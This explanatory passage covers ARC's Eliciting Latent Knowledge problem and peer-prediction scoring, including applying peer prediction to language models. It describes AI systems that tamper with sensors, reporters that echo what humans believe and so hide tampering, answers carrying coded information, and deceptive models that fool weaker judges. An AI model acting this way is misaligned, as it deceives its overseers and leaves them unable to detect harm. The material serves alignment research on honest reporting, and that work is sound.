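A better simulator can match the direct reporter by imitating an observer who checks all hundred vulnerabilities. It still reasons only with human concepts, but as thoroughly as it can. If the predictor forecasts normal-looking footage because it has detected vulnerability 9, this simulator will detect it too. If the operator's trick goes undetected even by the predictor, the direct reporter also gives the wrong answer. The two reporters therefore tie again in training. After training, the AI might corrupt the camera's memory through an effect in its transistors that no human knows about. Checking the hundred known vulnerabilities wouldn't reveal this, so the simulator would report that the diamond is safe.

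People could learn about the transistor effect if AI assistants helped them do science. Researchers have proposed ways to train such assistants safely, including debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and iterated amplification, which breaks hard tasks into parts small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work. With such assistants, the operator could devise and label thefts that nobody could understand before.

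Christiano and colleagues object that this approach could add too much to the cost of training the AI, which would tempt developers to do without it. Gradient descent can keep any change that improves the predictor's forecasts, whereas people have to understand each step they take. A network that predicts how proteins fold may therefore cost much less to train than one that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. If the added cost has to stay small, the predictor may know things that even well-assisted people don't, and the surviving reporter simulates the best-informed people possible on that budget.

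*Imitative generalisation* is meant to close this gap by using machine search to improve people's beliefs directly. For each possible change to those beliefs, a trained model works out what people would predict after adopting it. The search picks the change that leads to the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people consider improbable. If this worked, people would acquire the best picture of the world that the budget allows, instead of the best one they could reach by doing science. They could then label cases that the previous simulator would get wrong.

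The labels would still need the concepts that the questions are about. The best change to people's picture of the world might add facts about transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" alone. But it might drop those concepts, or keep the words and change what they refer to. Changing what the words refer to could be worse, because people might not notice. They would then have a picture that forecasts the footage extremely well, but they couldn't use it to tell whether the diamond is on the pedestal.

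### Ontology mismatch

This is the ontology mismatch that could make direct translation complicated. The easiest examples to picture come from physics, where people think about solid objects and the AI represents atoms. Christiano and colleagues don't think this kind of mismatch is likely, and they think the correct translation would be relatively easy to find if it did occur. An AI might also use concepts at a higher level than ours. For example, it could forecast social trends from how ideas spread without representing what any individual believes.

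Christiano, Cotra and Xu worry most about cases where the AI's model of the world differs from ours too messily to be described as higher or lower level. The AI's rules for how to think might be tangled up with its beliefs about particular things, or it might work from a mass of correlations with no clear structure. In 2021, they could recognise some of the computation inside large language models, but there was a lot they couldn't recognise.

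Christiano and colleagues still see some hope, because understanding a model of the world may be much easier than discovering it. Suppose aliens simulating our universe gave us the code and a program that turned it into video of our own lives. Discovering the rules unaided might have taken humanity tens of thousands of years. With the code to study, people might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once they found it. But the researchers want to explain how people would recognise the right match for any model they might receive. Until they can, they still have to search for a reporter, and they may find a simulator instead.

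### Penalties on the reporter

If two reporters answer every training question equally well, developers can break the tie with a penalty (a "regulariser"). Training then minimises

question-answering loss + *λ* × penalty,

where *λ* sets how much the penalty matters. The penalty can depend on how a reporter works as well as on what it says, so it can tell apart two reporters with the same answers.

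A penalty on complexity can stop favouring the direct reporter as the predictor grows. The direct reporter needs a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, and these definitions can grow with the predictor. A reporter that simulates a human needs the whole human model, but that model has a fixed size. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the human model takes 10 million parameters and the direct reporter needs one parameter for every thousand variables in the predictor. If the predictor has a billion variables, the direct reporter needs only 1 million parameters, so the penalty favours it. If the predictor has 100 billion, the direct reporter needs 100 million, and the penalty favours the human simulator. Training a separate reporter for each question reduces the number of definitions each reporter needs, but doesn't limit their length.

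A penalty on computation time is meant to favor the direct reporter, which can look up conclusions the predictor has already reached, over the simulator, which has to do the human inference itself. But lookup could still be slow in a predictor with 10¹³ variables, and the human inference might be fairly easy on the training cases. The training set would therefore need questions whose answers are very hard to infer from the footage but easy to look up. The contents of an encrypted message are hard to infer, but the predictor may not be able to read them either. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a suitable dataset exists, and they found this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones.

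The predictor computes the predicted footage last, so a reporter that relies on it looks suspicious. Developers could penalize a reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads. Suppose a thief steals the diamond and puts up a fake screen, which rips long after he has gone. The direct reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, because that determines what people will believe.

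The order can also be reversed. A thief might tamper with the camera so that it always shows a diamond, then take the real one only if nobody will be able to tell. Once he has tampered with the camera, the predictor can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, even though it hasn't yet computed whether he will steal it. A reporter that outputs "safe" as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe *or* that people will think so can therefore stop earlier than the direct reporter. The penalty favors this shortcut if it ever saves time in training.

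Another penalty is the logarithm of the number of predictors that a reporter works with. The direct reporter is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would produce nonsense in a predictor that stored its knowledge differently. The simulator reads only the inputs and the predicted footage, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. But a simulator can avoid the penalty by checking a few details of the predictor and answering nonsensically unless they are as expected. The simulator must then store a description of the predictor, which might be short even for an enormous one. For example, a simulation of physics can contain a huge number of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

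The last penalty compares a reporter's answers across different inputs. Suppose the vault stops a thief 1% of the time, and a harmless-looking action, such as repeatedly reading one location in memory, leads to camera tampering 49% of the time. People notice the action but think it leads to tampering only 1% of the time. The diamond appears safe if the vault stops the thief or the camera has been tampered with, which happens in about half of the runs. In those runs, people consider the two explanations equally likely, and either one is enough to explain what they see. Averaged over all runs, the simulator therefore gives tampering a probability of about 25% and a safe diamond about 25%, but gives both together less than 1%. If the two were unrelated, the probability of both would be about 6%. The direct reporter gives 49% for tampering, 1% for a safe diamond and 0.5% for both, as it should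 for unrelated events. People could penalise the simulator's odd correlation without knowing what the action does.

A dishonest reporter could try to keep its answers consistent across inputs, but this would be harder than fooling people on one input at a time, because it would have no information about which other inputs people would compare. Christiano and colleagues point to a similar result in the theory of computation, where a weak checker can verify far more by questioning two witnesses who can't communicate than by questioning one. To hide the correlation in the example, the reporter would need information about where human beliefs are wrong. It might learn this with little compute from a model only twice the size of the human one, without using a predictor a trillion times larger. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight", and think that some consistency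 check might well give honesty a large advantage.

Consistency alone isn't enough, as an early note shows. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* considers a translation *C* from the AI's states to human ones and requires that

*P*(*C*(*s*′)) = *C*(*P*′(*s*′)),

where *P*′ moves the AI's state *s*′ forward in time and *P* does the same for the human state. In words, translating and then predicting should give the same result as predicting and then translating. A translation that turns every state into an empty grid passes this test perfectly, because an empty grid stays empty.

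### Which remedies looked most hopeful

Christiano and colleagues thought that penalties on computation time and late-computed variables gave the direct reporter a real advantage, especially alongside consistency checks. Even if a dishonest reporter won, it might have to use direct translation as one of its steps. For example, the reporter that says "safe" as soon as it finds either reason has to look for evidence that the diamond really is safe. People could then try to extract the translation and discard the shortcuts, using imitative generalisation to find both. They thought it plausible, but less likely than not, that they could strengthen the penalties enough for this.

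The researchers were most excited about one of their vaguest ideas, which was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. Suppose the predictor has one neuron for "the diamond is in the room at minute 10" and another for minute 11, with a strong connection between them. The direct reporter's answers for the two minutes agree because of that connection. The simulator's answers agree because it searched for a story in which they would. A reporter that cheated more cleverly would also differ from the direct reporter, because its answers would be consistent due to its reasoning about the test. Developers could use this difference to choose between reporters, but only if they could define precisely what counts as a reason.

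For dealing with a powerful AI at short notice, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests training many reporters with different data and penalties, and distrusting any plan for which even one of them reports tampering. A reporter that simulates human judgment is unlikely to report a theft that people couldn't detect, so even one warning would deserve attention. This stops working if developers reward the reporters for disagreeing or raising alarms.

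By the end, the difficulties seemed less fundamental to the researchers than they had at the beginning. They had expected the core of the problem to be finding any loss that favoured the direct reporter. Several of their ideas appeared to favour it over the simplest human simulator, and they were no longer sure that there was a core difficulty. Christiano gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

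### The 2022 prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for proposals that survived all the counterexamples it had listed so far. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

Some proposals would reward reporters whose answers vary even when the footage is the same, since the human simulator's answers do not. But a reporter can also vary its answers by scrambling the predictor's internal state into an effectively random number and basing its answers on that.

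Suppose 100 runs produce the same footage, the diamond is gone in 30 of them, and people who see the footage put the chance of theft at 30%. The direct reporter outputs "gone" in exactly those 30 runs. The random-seed reporter outputs "gone" 30% of the time, so its answers vary just as much, but on average it identifies only 9 of the 30 thefts and raises 21 false alarms. The Alignment Research Center had already listed this counterexample, so the best proposals in the group received only honourable mentions.

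A more successful group of proposals would reward answers that are useful to a second AI. In the most common version, the second AI has to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. Scrambled answers don't help it much, because unscrambling them may take too much computation. But a reporter could pass information in code, for instance through its choice of words. Allowing only short answers and checking them for consistency makes this harder. Even so, the reporter could make up answers about facts the footage doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon, and use those answers as a code. When tampering is possible, the footage doesn't settle whether it has happened either.

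Another proposal would train a series of increasingly powerful predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalise changes from one reporter to the next. The first predictor might be simple enough that direct translation is the easiest method, and each update might then preserve it. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine-learning researchers similarly expect a system that is honest early in training to stay honest, because switching to dishonesty would require a larger change. The proposal could fail if a predictor starts to model the world in a second, quite different way. An honest reporter would need a new translation for the second way, and adding a human simulator for that part could be easier. The reporter would then be honest or not depending on how the predictor stores the relevant fact.

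The other main ideas met similar ends.

| Proposal | Why it might work | Bad reporter that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise reporters that another model could easily adapt to forecast people | The simulator contains a model of people | A simulator so scrambled that nobody can reuse its model of people |
| Penalise abrupt changes of answer between similar internal states | If a thief raises his screen faster and faster, the simulator's answer flips once the move fits between two frames | A simulator that changes its answers less abruptly than the direct reporter, because the predictor stores sentences, and adding "not" reverses their meaning |
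| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | Too little may remain to reconstruct the footage | One that reads a summary in which the compressor has stored the simulator's conclusions |
| Change the predictor's state to fit a "what if", then check the reporter's other answers | The answers should follow sensibly from the change | One that reads the change as a coded instruction and answers as a person would in that hypothetical case |
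| Let the predictor pass work to a model that reasons like a person | An honest description of the situation could save the predictor effort | One that invents a computer in the corner of the room, running a calculation that the predictor needs |

Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating people is much simpler and faster than direct translation, so they are less independent than they look. A good argument that direct translation is usually simpler and faster would weaken nearly all of them.

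### From translation to explanation

The Alignment Research Center's next approach was to ask whether the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason, which avoids translation. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes that researchers collect cases without tampering and explain, in terms of the predictor's own computation, why it forecasts a diamond in them. They would then test whether the same explanation applies in a new case.

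Normally, the picture stays the same because the camera keeps receiving light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because he made the fake to match. The normal explanation would fail even if the fake were an atom-by-atom copy, because the original arrangement would no longer be keeping the picture stable. This approach might work despite an ontology mismatch because researchers wouldn't need to find the concept "diamond" inside the predictor. However, they would need to define an explanation and find one in a large network. The Alignment Research Center had no adequate definition and saw a good chance that finding explanations would prove impossible.

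Other researchers have tested simpler detectors of this kind. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) used models' internal features to flag cases that differed substantially from those in training. The detectors worked very well on some tasks but not on others. The research group EleutherAI reports in *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* that its new methods, which tried to trace how a model produced its output, did not consistently beat simpler ones that used only the model's activations. These results suggest that a change in how a model reaches its answer often leaves some trace, but they don't show that a detector could recognise tampering done in a way no one has thought of.

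In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes a broader version of the plan. Researchers would find explanations for how a network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and build a better loss function from those predictions. He bets that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he considers very likely, and that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network was, which he puts at less than 50%. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

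Current technical work looks very different from the example of the diamond in the vault. The Alignment Research Center has launched a contest to improve its methods for estimating the behaviour of small neural networks with random weights by analysing them instead of running them on many inputs. One objection in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that the explanations would have to cover a model's scheming even when it contributed nothing to performance, without spending effort on countless other details that also contribute nothing. A researcher who had returned to the Center replied that it had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than in 2025.

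### Would a real model need a difficult translation?

According to Christiano and colleagues, many people who expect alignment to go well seem to assume that ontology mismatch will never really come up. If models and people converge on similar concepts, direct translation could be very simple. There is some reason to expect convergence, because camera footage is much easier to forecast with a concept of solid objects that stay where they are. The concept of a diamond is therefore useful to a predictor for the same reason it is useful to people. Even if a predictor used a strange method of tampering, it could still represent the diamond's location in a familiar way. The owner only needs it to report the location, so they would have to share only fairly ordinary concepts.

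The Alignment Research Center's small test cases give this view some support. One has a robot, a thief and a diamond in a grid of squares, with two cameras and a pressure plate as sensors. The Center saw "very little reason" to expect the simulator to be easier to learn in such cases. However, these cases involve only small, simple predictors, while the counterexamples rely on large, complicated ones. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues thought that language models might mostly use human concepts, but that some of their reasoning might have no short explanation, and that they might become harder to understand as they surpassed people. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still calls GPT-5.6, a current model, "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic". This shows how little researchers can explain, but the model could still have familiar concepts that they haven't yet found.

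Shared concepts would also make the simulator easier to learn. A predictor that models people may represent "people will think the diamond is there" as simply as "the diamond is there", and a reporter could read out either. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* adds that a model has to learn the human picture of the world anyway to interpret the questions, so simulating people requires very little more. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people might distinguish a neuron for the diamond from a neuron for human beliefs about it by looking at how each connects to other neurons, though a penalty on complexity alone might not separate them.

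If both answers are easy to read out, the result depends on which one training tends to select. Christiano's evidence on this in *Returning to ARC* is discouraging. When developers penalise bad behaviour, the model may keep seeking reward and try harder to avoid the penalty, and he says the last few years have made this look more likely. His evidence concerns how models act, though, and a reporter trained only to answer questions might generalise differently. He also gives current methods only a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

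## How can a report be scored when the truth is never seen?

A restaurant site that pays for reviews can't check whether a diner enjoyed her meal, but it can compare her review with other people's. Economists have designed payments based on such comparisons, an approach called *peer prediction*. Under these payments, each reviewer does best by being honest if the others are honest too. This suggests another way to reward honest reports about hidden facts, which requires several reporters with related information but doesn't require anyone to see the fact or examine how a reporter works.

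### Forecasting another person's report

The obvious scheme, paying a reviewer if her review agrees with someone else's, can reward a false review, as Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) show in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. In a restaurant version of their example, half the restaurants are good and half are poor. A diner has a good meal with probability 0.85 at a good restaurant and 0.45 at a poor one. After a bad meal, she still thinks the next diner has a 0.54 chance of a good one. If the site pays for agreement and she expects the next diner to report honestly, she should say that her meal was good.

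Miller and his co-authors instead have the site turn her review into a forecast of another diner's review. The site knows the probabilities above, so it can work out what she ought to expect. It forecasts a 0.54 probability that the other diner will report a good meal if she reports a bad one, and 0.71 if she reports a good one. It then uses a proper scoring rule to score the forecast against the other diner's review. With the Brier score, a diner who has had a bad meal expects a loss of 0.249 if she says so and 0.280 if she says it was good. She doesn't have to do this calculation herself, but she does have to trust the site to do it correctly and the other diner to be honest.

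Honesty is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can gain by being the only one to change strategy. The proof requires that different experiences lead to different forecasts of the other review, a condition called "stochastic relevance". Miller and colleagues show that this condition fails only by coincidence if different kinds of product give people different experiences.

A simpler case makes the incentives easier to compare. Good and poor restaurants are again equally common, but each diner's impression ("high" or "low") is now right 80% of the time. Two diners have the same impression if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

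0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

If a diner with a high impression reports "high", the site forecasts a 0.68 probability that the other diner will also report "high", and her expected Brier loss is 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.218. If she reports "low", the site forecasts 0.32 instead, and her expected loss is 0.218 + 0.36² = 0.347.

The payments can also make it worthwhile to visit the restaurant. Someone who stays at home and guesses has an expected loss of 0.282, 0.065 more than an honest diner's. If a visit costs $1 in time and trouble, the site has to pay a little over $15 per unit of loss avoided. Setting this rate only multiplies the score by a constant, so honesty is still the best strategy.

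### When everybody says "high"

The calculation assumed that the other diner was honest. If everyone says "high" regardless of what they thought of the food, the site still enters a forecast of 0.68, but the other review is now certain to be "high". Each diner's loss falls to 0.32² = 0.102, less than half of what honest diners expect. No diner gains by switching to "low", because that would raise her loss to 0.68² = 0.462. In this *uninformative equilibrium*, the reviews carry no information about the restaurants, and every reviewer earns more than she would if everyone were honest.

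Miller and colleagues knew that raters could collude. One of their remedies is to pay each rater her own score minus another rater's, which requires at least three raters. The payments then add up to zero, so the group can't gain by agreeing to report "high". But it doesn't lose anything either, and agreeing takes less effort than reviewing honestly. Miller and colleagues also suggest choosing the comparison rater at random after the reviews are in, and having an outside expert check suspicious patterns.

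*Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013) proves that almost all mechanisms of this kind have equilibria in which the designer learns nothing. If everyone else ignores what they saw, a diner's own experience doesn't help her predict their reports, so she has no reason to use it either. The paper also proves that no mechanism can give people a strict incentive to report truthfully without some assumption about what they know or what the designer knows about them.

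Many popular systems make no such assumptions and still collect useful answers. In the ESP Game, two players see the same picture, type words separately, and score when their words match. The game has produced labels for over a hundred million images. Waggoner and Chen show that rewarding agreement elicits the best answer according to the players' *common knowledge*, which is what they all know, know that the others know, and so on. An ornithologist who recognises a reed warbler but is paired with a stranger should therefore type "bird". That is fine for labelling pictures, but it discards the knowledge that the other player lacks.

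Peer prediction can discard an expert's knowledge too, even though it doesn't reward simple agreement. Miller and colleagues discuss an economic model of "yes-men", in which an employee forms her own view of a business decision and also picks up hints about her boss's view. If the firm scores her report against the boss's, both help her predict the boss's report, and no scoring function can extract only her own view. Asking about each kind of information separately can help, but only if the questioner knows which questions to ask. For example, a review panel might ask an economist how good a proposal is as economics and how good it is as computer science, so that she doesn't have to blend the two.

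### Bayesian truth serum

The restaurant site also had to know how common good restaurants were and how reliable diners' impressions were. It might estimate both from past reviews, but a survey on a new subject has none. *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (Prelec, 2004) avoids this requirement by asking each respondent for her own answer and for the share of people she thinks will give each answer.

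Let *x*ⱼ be the share of respondents who give answer *j*, and *y*ⱼ the share that one respondent predicted. Let *ȳ*ⱼ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for *j*, which is an average taken on the logarithmic scale. If her own answer is *k*, her score is

log(*x*ₖ / *ȳ*ₖ) + *w* Σⱼ *x*ⱼ log(*y*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ).

The first term, the *information score*, is positive if her answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. The second is the *prediction score*, multiplied by a positive weight *w*. It is a form of the logarithmic score applied to her predicted shares, and it reaches its maximum of zero when they match the actual shares.

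In the restaurant example, diners have good meals with probability 0.85 or 0.45, and we assume the survey is so large that the shares of "good" and "bad" answers match these probabilities. Honest respondents who had a good meal predict that 71% of people will say "good", and those who had a bad meal predict 54%. This gives the following information scores.

| Restaurant | Answer | Actual share | Geometric mean of predictions | Information score |
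|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Bad meal | 0.55 | 0.375 | 0.384 |
| Poor | Good meal | 0.45 | 0.609 | −0.302 |
| Good | Bad meal | 0.15 | 0.310 | −0.725 |
| Good | Good meal | 0.85 | 0.682 | 0.220 |

A diner who has just had a bad meal gives the restaurant a 0.79 chance of being poor. Her expected information score is 0.146 if she reports the bad meal and −0.190 if she says it was good, so she should report it even though she expects most people to say "good". Her own bad meal makes her think that bad meals are fairly common, while people who had good meals predict fewer of them. She therefore expects "bad" to be a more common answer than people predict on average.

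If everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone else will, the information score is log(1/1) = 0. Honest diners expect a higher score than that, so the truth serum removes some of the reward for empty agreement. The weight *w* matters because honest diners' imperfect predictions lower their total scores. At *w* = 1, the total scores always average to zero, so honesty and empty agreement give the group the same average, while a smaller weight favours honesty.

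Prelec's proof assumes that respondents share a common prior, meaning that they start with the same beliefs about restaurants and diners and differ only because of their own meals. The survey's designer doesn't have to know those beliefs. A diner who considers herself unusually fussy breaks this assumption. After a bad meal, she might still expect fewer complaints than other people predict, and she would then score higher by saying the meal was good. The proof also assumes that there are enough respondents that one person's answer hardly changes the shares, and that their meals are independent given the restaurant's quality.

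### Comparing answers across many questions

Uninformative agreement is easier to detect when people answer many similar questions. Someone who always says "high" agrees with her peers about every restaurant, but she would agree just as often if the site compared her review of one restaurant with their reviews of another. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) credits this multi-task approach to two papers from about the same time, one by Dasgupta and Ghosh and the other by Witkowski and Parkes.

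Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives a rater 1 point if she and a peer agree about a restaurant that both have reviewed. It then takes away 1 point if her review of a second restaurant matches the peer's review of a third. With impressions that are right 80% of the time, the average scores are

everyone honest: 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18
everyone says "high": 1 − 1 = 0
one rater reverses her reviews: 0.32 − 0.50 = −0.18.

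For questions with two possible answers, no equilibrium gives raters a higher score than honesty does, but another can give the same score. If everyone reverses their reviews, they agree as often as honest raters do, and the score is again 0.18.

When a question has more than two possible answers, two raters can give different answers that support the same conclusion. Shnayder and colleagues therefore extended the rule to *correlated agreement*, which counts any two answers as a match if they occur together more often than they would by chance. If 40% of reviews are "excellent" and 30% are "good", the first of two raters would say "excellent" and the second "good" 12% of the time by chance. If this happens for 15% of the restaurants both have reviewed, the rule counts the two answers as a match.

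Kong and Schoenebeck generalised the idea using *mutual information*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. A rater's pay depends on the mutual information between her reports and a peer's. She can't raise it by randomly distorting her reports or ignoring what she saw, because processing her signal can't add information about her peer's reports. In the restaurant example, two honest raters' reviews share 0.096 bits per restaurant. This falls to 0.024 bits if one rater randomly reverses a quarter of her reviews, and to zero if she always says "high".

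According to Liu and colleagues, these mutual-information mechanisms make honesty the best strategy whatever the other raters do, provided that each rater uses the same strategy for every question and answers infinitely many of them. Kong later achieved this with a finite number of questions. The questions also have to be similar enough that a rater's answers to one are evidence of how she answers the rest. A site could reasonably treat a thousand restaurants in one city as similar, but a single unusual question has no similar questions to compare it with.

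### Correcting a score for a noisy reference

The scores so far measure how a report relates to other reports. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, object that such a score doesn't reflect how good the report is. They wanted a score that would equal, on average, the one the report would get if someone checked it against the truth.

Their method starts with a noisy reference, such as another person's yes-or-no answer. As with the SmartVault's sensor, *α* and *β* are its chances of being right when the truth is yes and when it is no. If *S*(*q*, 1) and *S*(*q*, 0) are the proper scores for reporting probability *q*, the surrogate scores are

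reference says "yes": [*β* *S*(*q*, 1) − (1 − *α*) *S*(*q*, 0)] / (*α* + *β* − 1)
reference says "no": [*α* *S*(*q*, 0) − (1 − *β*) *S*(*q*, 1)] / (*α* + *β* − 1).

This is the same kind of correction as the Rogan–Gladen formula, but applied to the score instead of the forecast. It also requires that *α* + *β* is not 1, and it works with any proper scoring rule.

Take a report of 0.9 and a reference that is right 80% of the time in both directions. The ordinary Brier loss would be 0.01 if the truth is yes and 0.81 if it is no. The surrogate losses are −0.257 if the reference says "yes" and 1.077 if it says "no". When the truth is yes, the average is

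0.8 × (−0.257) + 0.2 × 1.077 = 0.01,

and when the truth is no, it is 0.81. The reference's mistakes therefore cancel out on average, though single scores vary more than they would with the truth. The variance is proportional to 1/(*α* + *β* − 1)², so a reference that is right 55% of the time needs 36 times as many questions as one that is right 80% of the time to give an equally precise average.

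Nobody tells the designer *α* and *β*, but reports from several people can reveal them. Suppose that three people answer each question, that they are equally reliable, and that their mistakes are independent once the truth is fixed. Let *p* be the share of questions whose true answer is yes. Then

one person says "yes": *pα* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *β*)
two people both say "yes": *pα*² + (1 − *p*)(1 − *β*)²
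all three say "yes": *pα*³ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *β*)³.

The designer can count how often each of these happens and solve the three equations for the three unknowns. If the shares are 0.62, 0.46 and 0.361, the only solutions are *p* = 0.7 with people who are right 80% of the time and *p* = 0.3 with people who are wrong 80% of the time. The designer can choose between them if they know whether "yes" or "no" is more often the true answer. Liu and colleagues require this one piece of outside information, and also that the two answers are not equally common.

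With enough people and questions, honesty is then the best strategy even if other people aren't honest, as long as their reports carry some information and each person treats all questions alike. If everyone reverses their answers, the designer can detect and correct this, which the multi-task rules could not do.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of human forecasts with known outcomes. Its scores reflected people's true accuracy better than the scores from other peer-based methods did. This is good evidence that the method can pick out accurate forecasters, but the study did not test whether paying people based on these scores would make them more honest.

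### Experiments with people

The best-known test of the truth serum's incentives is a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices, published by John, Loewenstein and Prelec in 2012. The researchers promised donations to charity and told one group that the amount would depend on how truthful their answers were, as scored by the truth serum. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others, and 22.5% admitted to stopping data collection early because they already had the result they wanted, compared with 15.6%.

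Few people would falsely confess to misconduct, so the higher figures probably reflect more honest answers. But the respondents knew that the score was supposed to reward truth, and some may have become more candid for that reason alone. Probably few of them worked out what the formula would pay them.

For most survey questions, nobody knows what the honest answers would be. Pickard, Frank and colleagues, in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, therefore tested the truth serum on questions whose honest answers have a known distribution across a large group, such as questions about the results of dice rolls. They found that the truth serum brought the answers closer to that distribution. Garcin and Faltings (2014), in *Swissnoise*, used an experimental polling platform to compare peer prediction with prediction markets, in which people trade contracts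 whose value depends on an event. The two performed similarly, and peer prediction could also handle questions that no later event would settle.

The results were much worse when people played against each other repeatedly. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, using a real-time game with several players. They inferred each player's strategy from their reports with a hidden Markov model, which tracks an unseen state that changes over time. Players coordinated on uninformative equilibria rather than settling on honesty. When they were paid a fixed amount instead, most were consistently truthful, so in that setting the scoring rule made people less honest than no incentive.

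These findings are compatible. A psychologist answering a survey once can't learn what other respondents do, and may believe the instruction that honesty pays. A player who sees her earnings after each round can find out that giving the same answer as everyone else pays better. Repeated play with feedback is the harder test, and the one where equilibrium analysis matters most. But Gao and colleagues' game doesn't show how people would behave under the later multi-task rules, which remove the extra reward for always giving the same answer.

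### Agreement about the wrong thing

Removing that reward doesn't stop people from coordinating on something irrelevant that varies from one question to the next. Suppose half of the restaurants have white tablecloths, regardless of quality, and all diners notice them. If everyone reports "high" for restaurants with tablecloths and "low" for the rest, two raters always agree about the same restaurant and agree about different ones half the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives them an average score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.18 for honest opinions about the food. Their reports also share one bit of mutual information, more than ten times as much as honest reviews. Both measures are higher because diners make fewer mistakes about tablecloths than about food.

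Liu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that people's signals are independent once the truth is fixed. They say that if people have "side information" that lets them coordinate, no mechanism can elicit truthful predictions from them without access to the truth. The assumption is reasonable when people make mistakes independently, but not when they all rely on the same misleading evidence.

The SmartVault has this problem. Imagine many similar vaults, of which 60% still hold their diamonds. In another 10%, a thief has left a fake that looks perfect on camera, so the footage shows a diamond in 70% of cases. Three people watch each vault's footage, and each independently reads it correctly 80% of the time. Any given viewer says "diamond" in 62% of cases, any given pair both say it in 46%, and all three say it in 36.1%. These shares match the earlier example, so the surrogate method again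 estimates that 70% of the vaults hold diamonds and that the viewers are right 80% of the time. Both estimates are correct for what the footage shows, but only 60% of the vaults hold diamonds.

The correction removes the viewers' individual mistakes but not the one they share, so a reporter that knew about a fake and gave the diamond a 0.02 chance of being there would have an expected surrogate loss of 0.96. A reporter that answered 0.98, as a human simulator might, would have an expected loss of only 0.0004.

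Peer prediction could still reward disclosure if enough peers knew about the fake. In the simple version that enters a forecast of 0.68 or 0.32, suppose that viewers who have been fooled say "diamond" 80% of the time. If all the peers have been fooled, a reporter that knows about the fake has an expected loss of 0.390 for saying "gone" and 0.174 for saying "diamond". If a share *m* of the peers also know and honestly say "gone", a randomly chosen peer says "diamond" with probability 0.8(1 − *m*). Saying "gone" has the lower expected loss when this probability is below one half, which requires *m* to exceed 37.5%.

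## Do peer-based scores work on AI models?

Peer prediction needs several respondents, and language models can provide any number of them. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used peer prediction to score and train models without giving the scoring program any correct answers.

### Predicting another model's answer

In their method, several models, called participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant was to give the answer it gave. It does this once without help and once after seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is

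log *P*(first answer | second answer) − log *P*(first answer).

If seeing the second answer raises the expert's probability for the first answer from 0.2 to 0.5, the second participant scores log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If a misleading answer lowers the probability to 0.1, the second participant scores −0.69. The participants take turns in both roles, and the program adds up the scores.

The answers are free text with reasoning, so the expert's probability for an answer is the probability it assigns to that exact text. The prompt labels the participants Alice and Bob. It contains three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then a new question with only Alice's answer. The program measures the probability the expert assigns to Bob's answer to the new question.

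Qiu and colleagues' first theorem extends an existing result from three agents to any number. It assumes that each participant has a "personal answer" and that everyone agrees on how these answers are related. Under these assumptions, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average score. As with Kong and Schoenebeck's payments, an honest participant's expected score is the mutual information between its answer and the others' answers. A participant can't increase this mutual information by altering its answer.

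Their second theorem, which is new, allows participants and experts to hold different beliefs, as long as those beliefs come from the same population and the differences are bounded. With enough participants and experts, honesty is very probably an approximate equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain more than a small amount by deviating from it. Neither theorem covers collusion.

### Weak experts and strong participants

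The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. To test resistance to deception, Qiu and colleagues ran copies of the same model with different prompts, some asking for informative answers and others for false but convincing ones. They measured how well the scores identified the honest copies. The participants had 2 to 27 billion parameters and the experts 0.135 to 7 billion. For comparison, the experts also acted as judges, marking each answer from 1 to 10.

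The judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive participants were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked better as the gap widened, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can't solve the case alone relies more on the witness, so an honest witness helps more and a lying one does more damage.

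Another test measured how closely each score tracked whether answers were correct. It also included a score based on consistency.

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Consistency | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
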